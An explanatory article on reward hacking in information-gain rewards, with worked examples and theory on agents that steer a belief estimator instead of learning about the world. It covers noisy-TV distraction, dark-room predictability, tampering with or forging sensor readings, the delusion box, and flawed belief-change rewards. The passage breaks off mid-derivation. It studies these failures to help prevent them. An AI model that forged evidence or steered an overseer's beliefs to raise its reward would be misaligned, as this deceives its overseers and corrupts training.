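# How agents game information-gain rewards by acting on the belief estimator instead of the world

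## Rewards computed from beliefs

An information-gain reward is a score that an artificial agent earns for reducing uncertainty. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and over many trials comes to favour the actions that earned high rewards. The reward usually measures success at a task, such as points in a game. An information-gain reward instead measures how certain a belief has become, or how far the latest observation changed it. The designer therefore needs a model or a person to hold the belief, and the agent can sometimes raise the reward by acting on that holder, or on the information that reaches it, without anyone learning anything true.

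Every such scheme has three parts. The *world* contains the fact in question, such as which disease a patient has. The *agent* chooses actions, such as movements, measurements or questions. The *estimator* forms a belief about that fact from the resulting observations, and the training program computes the reward from that belief. The estimator can be an exact probability calculation, a trained neural network or a human being. One network often serves as both agent and estimator, but the roles still need separate names because training changes the agent and relies on the estimator as a measuring instrument.

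### Why designers pay for information

One reason is that task rewards can be too rare to learn from. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) gives the example of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player moves between rooms collecting keys and torches and scores only on finding an object or reaching an exit. An agent that explores by acting at random almost never completes the sequence of actions needed to score, so it sees no reward and learns nothing. Designers can add rewards for intermediate steps by hand, but this takes expert knowledge and often introduces unexpected errors. An intrinsic reward, which the program computes from the agent's own experience or models, gives the agent a signal to learn from until it finds task rewards.

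In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber (2008) argued that curiosity is so generally useful when outside rewards are rare that designers should build it in rather than leave the agent to discover it. He assumed that a better explanation of the past can only help with later tasks, and mentioned but set aside the possibility that curiosity does harm.

Statisticians had a different and much earlier reason to measure information gain. Measurements take time and money, and *Optimal experimental design* (Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk, 2024) explains that the experimenter must decide where to put a sensor or what to observe before any data exist. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, proposed a measure for experiments whose object is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". The person who chooses the experiment normally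 wants the answer and so has no motive to fool the calculation, whereas an agent's training responds only to the score.

The newest use is in language models. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, give the example of a user who asks for a tax figure from a table that lists one value for 2018 and another for 2019. Models often choose one interpretation and answer, when a short question would have resolved the ambiguity. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, had a model, without training it, propose candidate questions in the game 20 Questions, then estimated the expected information gain of each and asked the best one. This raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over simply prompting the model for questions. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) uses the same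 quantity in a training reward, along with a term that favours a correct guess within three turns.

Training on final outcomes alone seems not to teach agents to ask informative questions. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026) found that during such training, agents' reward rose while the informativeness of their actions often levelled off or fell. The paper's explanation is that an informative question earns little reward when the agent fails to update its belief with the answer, so training does not reinforce asking such questions. Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem in *InfoPO*: when every attempt in a batch fails, an attempt that obtained the right information scores no better than the rest.

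### The quantities

A belief *b* gives each possible answer *x* a probability *b(x)*, and the probabilities sum to one. When an observation *o* arrives, an exact estimator uses Bayes' rule to compute a new belief *b′*. It multiplies each *b(x)* by the probability of seeing *o* if *x* were true, then rescales the results to sum to one.

Entropy is the uncertainty in a belief, one bit for a fair coin and zero for certainty:

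H(b) = −Σ b(x) log₂ b(x)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new belief has moved from the old one, and is zero only when the two are identical:

D(b′ ‖ b) = Σ b′(x) log₂ [ b′(x) / b(x) ]

Surprise is large when the model gave a low probability to what then happened:

S(o) = −log₂ p(o)

Prediction error is the squared distance between the observation and the model's single best forecast *ô*:

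E(o) = ‖o − ô‖²

Learning progress is the amount by which a model's error on an observation shrinks once the model has trained on it:

L(o) = E(o) before the update − E(o) after the update

Information gain is how far an observation moves a belief, which researchers measure either as the fall in entropy or as the KL divergence:

G = H(b) − H(b′), or G = D(b′ ‖ b)

The gain from an observation is unknown until the observation arrives, so designers rank actions by *expected* information gain, the average of G over possible observations, weighted by the probabilities the estimator assigns to them. The two versions of G have the same average, though they can differ on a single observation.

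Prediction error equals surprise, up to an additive constant and a scale factor, when the model's forecast is a bell curve of fixed width. Aubret and colleagues use "surprise" for how far a belief moves, measured by KL divergence, whereas here it always means how improbable an observation is. Schmidhuber describes three successive designs for the reward. The first, from 1990, rewarded prediction error. The second, from 1991, rewarded improvement in the predictor, because noise keeps prediction error high forever. The third, from 1995, rewarded the KL divergence between the beliefs before and after an observation.

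### A hidden bit and an imperfect sensor

Suppose a box holds a bit that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a sensor reports the bit correctly 80% of the time. The estimator starts with a belief of 0.5 in each value, which is one bit of entropy. The sensor reads 1. Bayes' rule multiplies 0.5 by 0.8 for the value 1, giving 0.4, and 0.5 by 0.2 for the value 0, giving 0.1. Rescaled, the belief is 0.8 in the value 1 and 0.2 in the value 0. Its entropy is

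−0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.722 bits,

so the reading brought 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits of information gain. The KL divergence comes to the same figure, since the belief started out even. A reading of 0 would have produced the mirror image, so 0.278 bits is also the expected gain.

The surprise of that reading was a full bit, because the estimator had assigned equal probability to both possible readings. Only 0.278 bits of it concerned the hidden value. The other 0.722 bits came from the sensor's unreliability and would remain even if the hidden value were already known. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, states the general rule that uncertainty about the next observation is the sum of an irreducible part, which no further data would remove, and a reducible part, which is the expected information gain. For a second reading, the sum is 0.722 + 0.182 = 0.904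 bits. As readings accumulate, the gain shrinks towards zero and the average surprise settles at 0.722 bits.

The same subtraction can also be used to separate good questions from bad ones in conversation. Choudhury and colleagues illustrate it with a game in which the player must identify a famous person. If the player asks whether the person is European, the answer is uncertain beforehand (0.97 bits) but nearly settled for any particular candidate (0.17 bits), so the expected gain is 0.80 bits. If the player asks whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal, the answer is also uncertain beforehand (0.89 bits), but it is almost as uncertain for each candidate (0.88 bits), so the expected gain is 0.01 bits.

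### Four ways to raise the reward

The agent is meant to earn reward by taking readings to learn the bit. Its expected information gain from readings cannot exceed one bit, however many it takes, because it started with one bit of uncertainty. The other ways to earn reward either have no such limit or take less effort, and each needs only a small addition to the example.

If the agent can also flip a coin beside the box whenever it likes, every flip has a surprise of one bit, while the second sensor reading averages 0.904 bits. From that reading on, a reward for surprise favours the coin, although the coin gives no information about the box. This is the noisy-TV problem, named after the television static that can hold such an agent's attention. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, prove a version of it for a machine whose alarm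 may never ring. At startup, the agent must choose between a mode that reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and a mode that shows random digits and colours generated by a fully known rule. Every optimal agent rewarded for surprise skips the revealing mode, however much it discounts later rewards, while an optimal agent rewarded for information gain about the alarm chooses the revealing mode.

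Flipping the coin earns no information gain as long as the belief is only about the box. If the designer's question covers everything in the room, the face of the coin is one more fact to find out, and each flip yields a new bit of genuine gain. Belikov makes the same point with a fair die and calls the resulting behaviour "camping on a toy".

If the agent also has a switch that sets the bit to 0, one press makes it justifiably certain of the current value but erases whatever the box held before. This is the dark-room problem, in which a reward for certainty favours situations where nothing unexpected can happen, and the agent can seek out or create such situations. Schmidhuber compared two extremes, an agent sitting in the dark and an agent facing white noise, and argued that neither has anything left to learn.

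In the last case, the agent tampers with the sensor so that it always reads 1, while the estimator still treats each reading as fresh and 80% reliable. The belief then climbs towards certainty whatever the box contains. This is steering, which means choosing actions for the belief they produce in an observer, whether or not that belief is true. Estimators can also misread their inputs when no agent is exploiting them. Choudhury and colleagues found that language models as strong as GPT-4o often proposed candidates that contradicted earlier answers and became overconfident early, and that both faults grew as the conversation lengthened.

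### Level, change and accuracy

A reward can score how certain a belief is, how much it changed, or how close it is to the truth. A sensor that sometimes errs is enough to make these scores differ. The table shows how the belief about the hidden bit changes after a first reading and then after a second that contradicts it. Accuracy is the logarithm of the probability that the belief gives to the true value. All columns except the second are in bits.

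| Event | Belief in the true value | Entropy afterwards | Fall in entropy | KL divergence | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reading, correct | 0.5 → 0.8 | 0.722 | 0.278 | 0.278 | +0.678 |
| First reading, wrong | 0.5 → 0.2 | 0.722 | 0.278 | 0.278 | −1.322 |
| Second reading contradicts a correct first | 0.8 → 0.5 | 1 | −0.278 | 0.322 | −0.678 |
| Second reading contradicts a wrong first | 0.2 → 0.5 | 1 | −0.278 | 0.322 | +1.322 |

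A wrong first reading increases certainty and shifts the belief exactly as much as a correct one. In the bottom row, accuracy improves the most, but certainty falls.

Lindley's proposal, as *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* presents it, rewards an experiment by the negative entropy of the resulting belief. Rewarding the reduction in entropy at each step is equivalent over a whole run, because the reductions add up to the starting entropy minus the final entropy. Rewards based on KL divergence do not cancel in this way. An agent whose belief goes from 0.5 to 0.8 and back to 0.5 receives a total reward of 0.600 bits, even though its belief has not changed overall.

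Kong and colleagues reward change in a form that requires no correct answer. After the user replies, their program computes how probable the agent's next action is with the reply in view, and how probable the same action would be with a placeholder in the reply's position. The average difference in log probability is the reward for having asked. They prove that some of this quantity is necessary for success. To pick the right one of M equally likely intentions with an error rate of at most δ, an agent must accumulate in expectation at least

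log M − h(δ) − δ log(M − 1),

where h(δ) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability δ. For the hidden bit and an error rate of 20% the bound is 0.278 bits, just what one reading supplies. The theorem does not run in reverse, however, because an agent whose actions follow an irrelevant signal also scores highly. Kong and colleagues therefore combine the reward with one for task success, and give the information term more weight when the attempts in a batch all score about the same on the task.

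Li and colleagues reward a clarifying question by how much the user's reply raises the log probability that a reference model gives to the correct answer, which is included in the training data. They freeze the reference model before training starts. An earlier method, IGPO, also used the probability of the correct answer but computed it with the model being trained. Li and colleagues object that this score drifts as the model changes.

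In the ideal case, the distinction makes no difference on average. The first reading changes accuracy by an expected 0.8 × 0.678 − 0.2 × 1.322 = 0.278 bits, which equals the information gain. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) gives the general form, in which scoring beliefs by the log probability they give the truth yields expected information gain. But this average is calculated from the estimator's own model of the world, and it matches the real average change in accuracy here only because the sensor really is right four times in five. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) calls this dependence on the model an arguably unavoidable shortcoming of the whole approach, since the designer is reasoning about data that do not exist yet.

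A grounded reward, which scores the belief against the true answer, removes the incentive to use the coin or the doctored sensor. It still rewards pressing the switch, because the belief that the bit is 0 is correct after the press. Preventing this requires scoring the belief against the bit's value before the agent touched the box. A grounded reward also requires someone who knows the answer, which is easy to arrange with a training set of solved questions but hard in the cases where people most want to learn something.

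### Kinds of evidence

Evidence on these failures ranges from proofs to observations of products in use. A proof can establish what the best possible agent would do under a given reward, but not whether real training would find that behaviour. Simulations can test this and let the experimenter compare every belief with the truth, but they are small and artificial. Experiments on language models use learned estimators like those developers use, mostly on questions with known answers. Studies of people, and of deployed systems that respond to them, are the closest to the practical worry but the hardest to interpret, because researchers can infer a person's belief only from what the person says or does, and many things besides the system can change it.

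## Theory: what information gain guarantees when updating is exact

An agent can exploit very little in an estimator that applies Bayes' rule exactly to a correct model of how observations arise. The algebra behind this is short, and it distinguishes the forms of gaming that depend on a flawed estimator from those that work even on a perfect one.

### Three consequences of Bayes' rule

Write p(o | x) for the probability of observing *o* if the answer is *x*, and p(o) for the probability that the estimator gives to *o* before seeing it. The average of the new belief over all possible observations is

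Σₒ p(o) b′(x) = Σₒ p(o) · p(o | x) b(x) / p(o) = b(x),

because the probabilities p(o | x) sum to one. The expected posterior equals the prior. In the sensor example, suppose a first reading has raised the belief in the value 1 to 0.8. A second reading of 1 has probability 0.68 and would raise the belief to 0.941. A reading of 0 has probability 0.32 and would return the belief to 0.5. The average is 0.68 × 0.941 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.8. By choosing what to observe, the agent decides how widely the belief may swing, but no choice moves it towards a favoured answer on average.

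Averaging the KL divergence in the same way gives

Σₒ p(o) D(b′ ‖ b) = Σ p(o, x) log₂ [ p(o, x) / (p(o) b(x)) ] = I(X; O).

The right-hand side is the *mutual information* between the answer and the observation, which is the KL divergence between their joint distribution and the distribution they would have if they were independent. Since a KL divergence is never negative, expected information gain is never negative, and it is zero only when the observation is independent of the answer. A single observation can still reduce certainty. Belikov points out that the log ratio inside the sum can be negative for a particular pair of events, although its average cannot. For example, the second sensor reading lowers entropy by 0.399 bits with probability 0.68 and raises it by 0.278 bits with probability 0.32, for an average gain of 0.182 bits.

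The third result concerns signals that pass through something on their way to the estimator. Let a signal *z* depend on the observation *o* by some rule, possibly a random one, that makes no further use of the answer. Anyone who has seen *o* learns nothing more from *z*, so

I(X; O) = I(X; Z) + I(X; O | Z) ≥ I(X; Z).

By the data-processing inequality, processing a reading cannot add information about the world. If a bad cable flips one sensor reading in ten, the sensor is right 74% of the time instead of 80%, and the expected gain from a first reading drops from 0.278 to 0.173 bits. No later filter, summary or rewording can restore the difference.

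The expected total gain over a run equals the mutual information between the answer and the whole history, which cannot exceed the entropy of the starting belief. This limits the loophole in KL rewards, where two contradictory readings earned 0.600 bits even though the belief ended where it began. Averaged over every pair of readings, the reward is 0.278 + 0.182 = 0.460 bits, which is the information two readings provide about the bit. An agent can receive 0.600 bits by chance, but it cannot plan to.

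### Which kinds of gaming this rules out

The agent gains nothing from the coin beside the box or from selective reporting. If it reports every reading of 1 and withholds every reading of 0, an estimator that knows this rule treats silence as a 0.

Tampering fails for the same reason, even when the estimator gives it a probability below 1. Suppose the estimator assigns probability 0.5, independently of the bit, to the agent having jammed the sensor so that it always reads 1. A first reading of 1 then has probability 0.9 if the bit is 1 and 0.6 if the bit is 0, so the belief that the bit is 1 rises to 0.6 instead of 0.8. After ten readings of 1 in a row, the belief falls back to 0.525, because such a long run is much stronger evidence that the sensor is jammed than that the bit is 1. An estimator that assigned no probability to tampering would by then be more than 99.999% certain that the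 bit is 1.

These results require the estimator's prior to match how often each answer occurs. The estimator must also assign the correct probability to each observation under every action available to the agent, including tampering, and it must update exactly. The cap on total gain further requires that the answer not change while the agent investigates. If the estimator's model is wrong, the averages above no longer describe what happens in the world.

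### Agents that seek only knowledge

The small field of universal reinforcement learning studies agents that are assumed to meet the first three conditions. Its central model is Marcus Hutter's AIXI, an idealised agent that no computer could run. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more prior weight, and plans to maximise expected reward. Laurent Orseau replaced this reward with a measure of knowledge, so the agent's only goal was to explore.

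The first version, from 2011, sought improbable observations. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, explain when this works. The agent's probability for an observation *e* is a weighted average over hypotheses ν about the environment:

p(e) = Σ w(ν) ν(e).

If every hypothesis is deterministic, each ν(e) is 0 or 1. An observation with p(e) below one then rules out some hypothesis, so surprise is a fair measure of learning. If hypotheses can contain randomness, p(e) can stay low even after the weights *w* have settled, so a reward computed from p(e) alone cannot distinguish learning from randomness. The thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) finds that seeking entropy and seeking information coincide for classes of deterministic environments and differ elsewhere.

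Even in the deterministic case, an agent can prefer the wrong action if the possible worlds may stop and return nothing. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives an example with two such worlds. One action reveals which world is real but produces an observation only a tenth of the time. Another produces an observation half the time, but it is the same in both worlds, so the agent learns nothing from it. If the agent ignores the probability of getting no observation, it values the first action at 0.432 bits and the second at 0.5, so it prefers the second. Rescaling the probabilities to sum to one removes the error.

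Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, dealt with noise by rewarding expected information gain about which environment is the true one. They show that the resulting agent does not treat noise as information, learns to predict the consequences even of actions it does not take, and avoids inescapable traps. In an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau explained why it is a mistake to define knowledge as the ability to predict the future: an agent can achieve it by jumping into a trap where every action leads to the same observation. This trap is another dark room, and an agent rewarded for information gain places no value on it because nothing remains to be learned there.

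### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau had asked what such agents would do if they could rewrite their own inputs. Their *delusion box* sits between the agent and an inner environment. At each step the agent supplies a program along with its ordinary action, the box applies that program to the inner environment's output, and the agent sees only the result. At first the program passes everything through unchanged. The inner environment has no access to the program.

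Ring and Orseau compared four agents:

- An ordinary reward-seeking agent receives its reward as part of the observation, so it can program the box to show the maximum reward for ever. It does so at the latest when its probability that a box exists exceeds 1/(2 − r), where r is the reward it expects without the box, on a scale from 0 to 1. For r = 0.5 the threshold is two thirds.
- A goal-seeking agent gets its payment when a certain string of observations appears, and each step of delay halves the payment. If the real route takes ten steps and the string is only four observations long, a probability of 1/64 is enough to make the box the better option.
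- A prediction-seeking agent makes many mistakes in a complex world and hardly any on a constant stream of its own making. It blinds itself.
- A knowledge-seeking agent tries to shrink the total prior weight of the environments that still fit its history. Canned observations can rule out environments without a box, but they leave every environment with a box standing, whatever its inner world is like. To narrow these down, the agent has to look at the inner world.

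In the interview, Orseau said in general terms that "knowledge cannot be faked by manipulating the environment", because the agent already knows whatever it would plant there.

The data-processing inequality gives a firmer result for an agent rewarded for expected information gain about the inner environment. Instead of loading a program into the box, the agent could leave the box idle, receive the raw observation and run the same program in its own memory. The history it collects with an idle box therefore contains all the information the altered history would have. Using the box can never raise the expected reward, and lowers it whenever the program discards relevant information.

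Ring and Orseau claimed less than this. They call their results "statements" backed by "arguments", not theorems. Their statement about knowledge concerns an idealised agent that already knows the true environment, and they conclude only that this agent "will not consistently use" the box. Their environments are also deterministic programs, and they use the early measure of knowledge, which rewards improbable observations. Orseau conceded to Muehlhauser that this agent might stare at a detuned television forever, and that one could well call this self-delusion. So the 2011 argument rules out fictions that the agent writes itself but not meaningless randomness from outside, which the 2013 reward does rule out.

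With either reward, the box changes what goes into the belief calculation but not the calculation itself. Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and overwrite the agent's code, and argued that a reward-seeking agent with a delusion box would behave like an agent whose only aim is survival. The knowledge seeker must also protect its code, but survival alone gives it no reward. Ring and Orseau did not consider an agent that edits its own record of what it believes. Orseau mentioned related work in which the environment can alter the agent's memory, and said that such changes seem difficult for an agent to detect.

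The other limit, which matters more for oversight, is that all of this work treats the agent and the estimator as the same system, so the estimator already has the information about any evidence the agent plants. When the estimator is a separate system without that information, the protection depends entirely on how well it models possible tampering, as in the example of the suspected sensor.

### The alarm that may never ring

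A reward can fail to favour the most informative actions even when an agent can't increase it by deceiving itself. Viteri and colleagues test this using exact optima. Their machine has an alarm that rings at most once. The prior gives probability 1/2 to "never", 1/4 to the first alarm tick, 1/8 to the second, and so on.

The agent has three buttons: inspect, play-0 and play-1. The first press permanently sets the mode to inspecting or playing. Inspecting returns one of four labels, which encodes a random colour and whether the alarm will ever ring. Playing returns one of the four labels at random. From then on, display ticks alternate with alarm ticks. On an alarm tick, the agent learns in either mode whether the alarm is ringing at that moment. On a display tick, the inspecting agent sees a blank, while the playing agent sees the digit it has just pressed, shown in a random colour.

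To compare two policies, Viteri and colleagues ask whether someone holding the history from one could use it to produce a convincing history of the other, without being told which world is real. Someone with an inspecting agent's history can do this by copying the alarm ticks and generating the display at random. The reverse is impossible because, however long the playing agent has waited in silence, the alarm may be due later or never, and the agent's history looks the same in both cases. Any attempt to reconstruct the inspection answer must therefore be wrong at least half the time in one of those worlds.

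The expected rewards at each stage, in bits, follow from the prior:

| Stage | Surprise, inspecting | Surprise, playing | Information gain, inspecting | Information gain, playing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startup | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| First display tick | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| First alarm tick | 0.5 | 0.811 | 0.5 | 0.811 |
| Second display tick | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second alarm tick | 0.25 | 0.488 | 0.25 | 0.488 |
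| All stages, for ever | 3 | unlimited | 2 | 2 |

Under a reward for surprise, playing is at least as good as inspecting at every stage, so no discount makes inspection worthwhile. Playing earns reward from the coloured display. It also earns more from the alarm ticks, because an agent that skipped the inspection knows less and has more left to be surprised by. A reward based on squared prediction error ranks the two modes the same way.

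Count-based rewards favour observations that the agent has seldom seen. In the version that Viteri and colleagues analyse, an observation that has already occurred N times gives a reward of 1/√(N + 1). An inspecting agent only ever sees at most two non-blank labels, and its total reward over H steps is at most 2√H + 2. An agent that always presses play-1 keeps seeing several labels, and its total is at least 2√(2H − 4) − 4. At 64 steps, the inspecting agent's upper bound is 18 and the other agent's lower bound is 18.3. The gap widens as H grows, so the best policies skip the inspection for every horizon of 64 steps or more.

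*Empowerment* is the largest possible mutual information between the agent's actions and a later observation, so it measures how much the agent can influence what it observes. A live display gives the agent one bit of influence, since the button determines the digit. The alarm and the blank display give none. Playing therefore earns an average of half a bit per step forever, while inspecting earns nothing after startup. The agent is rewarded for having a button that still does something, and it would lose that by inspecting.

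Other objectives fail in separate small examples. Under the *maximum occupancy principle*, which rewards varied actions and outcomes, the best policies read a hidden bit only a third of the time. Compression progress, Schmidhuber's proposed reward, can fail when one button shows a hidden fact about the world and another shows a meaningless random bit. Viteri and colleagues prove that if the designer fixes the compressor before deciding which button is which, then under one of the two arrangements some optimal policy never learns the fact. Telling the compressor about the arrangement could remove the problem.

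Information gain avoids these failures as long as later rewards count for less. After startup, the inspecting agent has gained 1 bit and the playing agent 0. After the first alarm tick the totals are 1.5 and 0.811, and after the second they are 1.75 and 1.299. The discounted sum of the gains equals a weighted average of these running totals with positive weights, so a policy with a higher total at every stage also has a higher discounted sum. The same holds for the *Brier* reward, which is the squared change in the belief.

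The agent prefers to inspect under any discounting, however slight, but has no preference without it, so the discount is more than a technical convenience here. Without discounting, both columns of the table add up to two bits, the entropy of the prior, and every policy ties, including those that never inspect. The playing agent's average uncertainty falls to zero as the silence lengthens, because the prior probability of a very late alarm is so small, but the agent can never distinguish a very late alarm from none at all.

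### When the guarantee is complete

The tie depends on there being infinitely many possible worlds. Viteri and colleagues prove a general theorem for the case where the worlds, actions and observations are all finite in number and the prior gives every world a positive probability. The theorem covers any continuous, strictly convex score of a belief, meaning one whose average over two different beliefs always exceeds its value at their midpoint. Negative entropy and the sum of squared probabilities are both such scores. If the agent's reward is the expected eventual rise in the score, undiscounted, then a policy that gathers strictly better evidence than another earns strictly more. If some policy gathers evidence that can replace the evidence from any other policy, the optimal policies are exactly those that gather such evidence.

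The proof starts from the expected-posterior identity. If a decoder can turn policy A's history into policy B's, then B's belief is the average of the beliefs that A might have held, and convexity gives A the higher expected score. If the scores are nearly equal, A's beliefs can hardly differ from that average, so a decoder could rebuild A's history from B's with a small average error. With finitely many worlds, the least likely one has some probability *a* above zero, so an average error of ε means an error of at most ε/*a* in any single world, and equal scores therefore mean equally good evidence. In the alarm example, the probabilities of the worlds shrink towards zero, so no such *a* exists, and a negligible average error still allows an error of one half in a world where the alarm rings very late.

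The theorem ranks policies but does not guarantee that a good one exists. For example, if four worlds differ in two hidden bits, and the agent's first action reveals one bit of its choosing but all later observations are blank, then no policy can learn both bits, whatever the reward. Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that rewards every strict improvement in evidence over any set of worlds, finite or infinite, but they prove that no general algorithm can compute such scores. Finite approximations gave mixed results. In a planning study over 22 small sets of worlds, one approximation beat the Brier reward in 18 and lost in two, but an earlier benchmark had produced no wins over Brier.

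### Three bits in stages or four at once

Even with finitely many worlds, a reward can fail if it measures the wrong kind of change. The 2013 paper on knowledge-seeking agents also considered rewards for how far a belief moves in one step. The *absolute* reward is Σ |b′(x) − b(x)|, and the *Hellinger* reward is Σ (√b′(x) − √b(x))². Both favour inspection in the alarm example, with or without discounting, but Viteri and colleagues found a case with only sixteen worlds in which both fail.

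Each world is a string of four fair bits. The first action is a permanent choice. "Full" reveals all four bits at once. "Partial" reveals the first three, one per step, and never the fourth. Without discounting, the totals are:

| Reward | Full | Partial |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain (bits) | 4 | 3 |
| Brier | 0.938 | 0.438 |
| Hellinger | 1.5 | 1.757 |
| Absolute | 1.875 | 3 |

Learning one bit halves the number of worlds still possible, and the absolute reward for a halving is always 1, whether sixteen worlds become eight or four become two. But the reward for any single step can never exceed 2, because the probabilities in a belief sum to one. Going from sixteen worlds to one in a single step therefore earns only 1.875, while three halvings earn 3. The Hellinger reward has the same ceiling of 2 per step and gives 0.586 for each halving. An agent that maximises either reward prefers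 the three halvings ("partial"), even though it then learns less, more slowly, and can only ever guess the fourth bit. Only steep discounting can change this preference, which holds whenever each step's reward is worth at least 90% of the one before.

Information gain and the Brier reward avoid this problem because each is, on average, the change in a fixed score of the belief, so the intermediate scores cancel when the rewards are added up. A distance between beliefs is not a change in such a score, so its total depends on the intermediate beliefs. A designer who replaces information gain with another measure of belief change can therefore lose the guarantee, even with a perfect estimator and sixteen equally likely worlds. This case does not contradict the 2013 result about predicting actions not taken, because that result covers only what the agent could still do, and once it has chosen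 "partial", no later action would have revealed the fourth bit.

### Facts that keep changing

Everything so far assumed a fixed answer. If the question is about the current state of something that changes, the cap on total gain does not apply, and an agent can earn information gain indefinitely. Before the agent looks at a newly thrown fair die, each face has probability 1/6 and the entropy is ln 6, about 1.79 nats. (A nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits.) After the agent looks, the entropy is zero. Every throw creates a new fact to learn, so an agent that looks after each of a thousand throws gains about 1,792 nats.

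Every belief the estimator forms here is true. Scoring the belief against the correct answer doesn't help either, since the log probability of the face that came up rises from ln(1/6) to zero, a gain of the same 1.79 nats. Exact updating guarantees that the agent has learned something, but not that the information was wanted.

Throwing the die raises the entropy by 1.79 nats, and the next look lowers it again. If the program subtracts the increase from the reward, a full cycle of throwing and looking gives no net reward. But the program still rewards the agent for pressing the switch that sets the hidden bit to 0, which encourages the agent to make its surroundings predictable, as in the dark room problem. If the program instead starts measuring entropy only after the action has taken effect, it gives no reward for pressing the switch, because the estimator already models the switch's effect.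 It does reward every throw and look, so the agent can keep collecting reward for trivial information.

The designer doesn't have to choose which variables count if the agent is rewarded for learning about something permanent, such as how a die is loaded. Suppose every possible set of six face probabilities is equally likely at the start. The first throw then yields 0.34 nats about the loading, the second yields 0.30, and later gains shrink towards zero, so the agent eventually learns more by observing something else. But many useful questions concern things that change, such as a patient's temperature or a vehicle's position. For those, the designer has to choose which variables count, because throws of a die in the same room can provide more information than the patient does.

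## Theory: what fails when the estimator is learned or can be influenced

The exact estimator withstood a jammed sensor only because it assigned jamming a realistic probability. Now suppose the agent can set the sensor's display to 0 or 1 whenever it likes, while the estimator still treats every reading as independent and correct 80% of the time.

### Three forged readings

The agent makes the sensor read 1 three times. Each reading of 1 multiplies the odds that the bit is 1 by 0.8/0.2 = 4. The odds start even, so after three readings they stand at 64 to 1, and the belief in the value 1 is 64/65 = 0.985. Its entropy is

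−(64/65) log₂(64/65) − (1/65) log₂(1/65) = 0.115 bits,

so a reward for the fall in entropy pays 1 − 0.115 = 0.885 bits.

The readings are independent of the bit, which is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. If it is 1, the belief's log score is log₂(64/65) = −0.022. If it is 0, the score is log₂(1/65) = −6.022. The average is −3.022, whereas the starting belief scored −1 in either case. The expected score has therefore fallen by 2.022 bits, even though the agent has collected most of the one bit of reward available.

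Three genuine readings all agree with probability 0.8³ + 0.2³ = 0.52. If they agree, 0.115 bits of entropy remain; otherwise, 0.722 bits remain. The expected gain is therefore 0.594 bits, about two thirds of the gain from forging three readings. Further forged readings add almost nothing to the reward, which cannot exceed one bit, but each lowers expected accuracy by about one more bit. After ten forged readings in total, expected accuracy has fallen by 9 bits.

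A short identity separates what the readings are worth from what the estimator makes of them. Let b* be the belief that an exact estimator would hold if it knew how the readings really arose. If the starting belief is correct, then

expected change in accuracy = I(X; O) − E[ D(b* ‖ b′) ].

The first term is the information in the readings, and the second is the loss from misreading them. Exact updating makes the second term zero. With forged readings, the first term is zero and the second is the divergence from 0.985 to 0.5, which is 2.022 bits. An ungrounded reward depends only on the estimator's beliefs, so the same beliefs earn the same reward in both cases.

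### A wrong model without any tampering

The second term can be large even if the agent never tampers with the sensor. In *Information-Based Objective Functions for Active Data Selection*, MacKay (1992) derived three criteria for choosing informative measurements. All three assume that the true explanation is among the hypotheses under consideration, and MacKay warned that this assumption "may prove to be their main weakness".

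In the hidden-bit example, a small error in the estimator's sensor model is enough to make a rewarded reading reduce expected accuracy. Suppose the sensor is right only 60% of the time, but the estimator's model still uses 80%. A reading earns the usual 0.278 bits, but the expected change in accuracy is 0.6 × 0.678 − 0.4 × 1.322 = −0.122 bits. A reading lowers accuracy on average whenever the sensor's true reliability is below about 66%.

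A second sensor that is right 75% of the time, and that the estimator models correctly, offers 0.189 bits of real information. An agent rewarded for information gain still uses the first sensor, because the estimator credits it with 0.278 bits. The agent picks the option that the model overrates, without forging anything. The more options it has, the more likely it is that the model badly overrates one of them. A learned belief model will usually have such errors wherever its training data were thin. *Distill-Belief* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) names the exploitation of these errors as the main obstacle to using a fast learned belief to reward a search robot.

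### Paying for movement

Rewarding the KL divergence at each step encourages a different kind of forgery. Making the sensor read 1 three times now earns 0.278 + 0.117 + 0.034 = 0.429 bits, less than the 0.594 bits expected from honest readings. The agent does better by making the sensor give contradictory readings, because each contradictory pair earns 0.600 bits, which an agent facing an exact estimator could collect only by luck. By controlling the display, the agent can repeat the pair forever, so the cap on total gain no longer holds.

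| Three readings | Fall in entropy (bits) | Sum of KL divergences (bits) | Change in expected accuracy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, on average | 0.594 | 0.594 | +0.594 |
| Forged: 1, 1, 1 | 0.885 | 0.429 | −2.022 |
| Forged: 1, 0, 1 | 0.278 | 0.878 | −0.322 |

For a yes-or-no question, moving a belief from *p* to *q* and back pays

D(q ‖ p) + D(p ‖ q) = (q − p) × [ log₂(q/(1−q)) − log₂(p/(1−p)) ],

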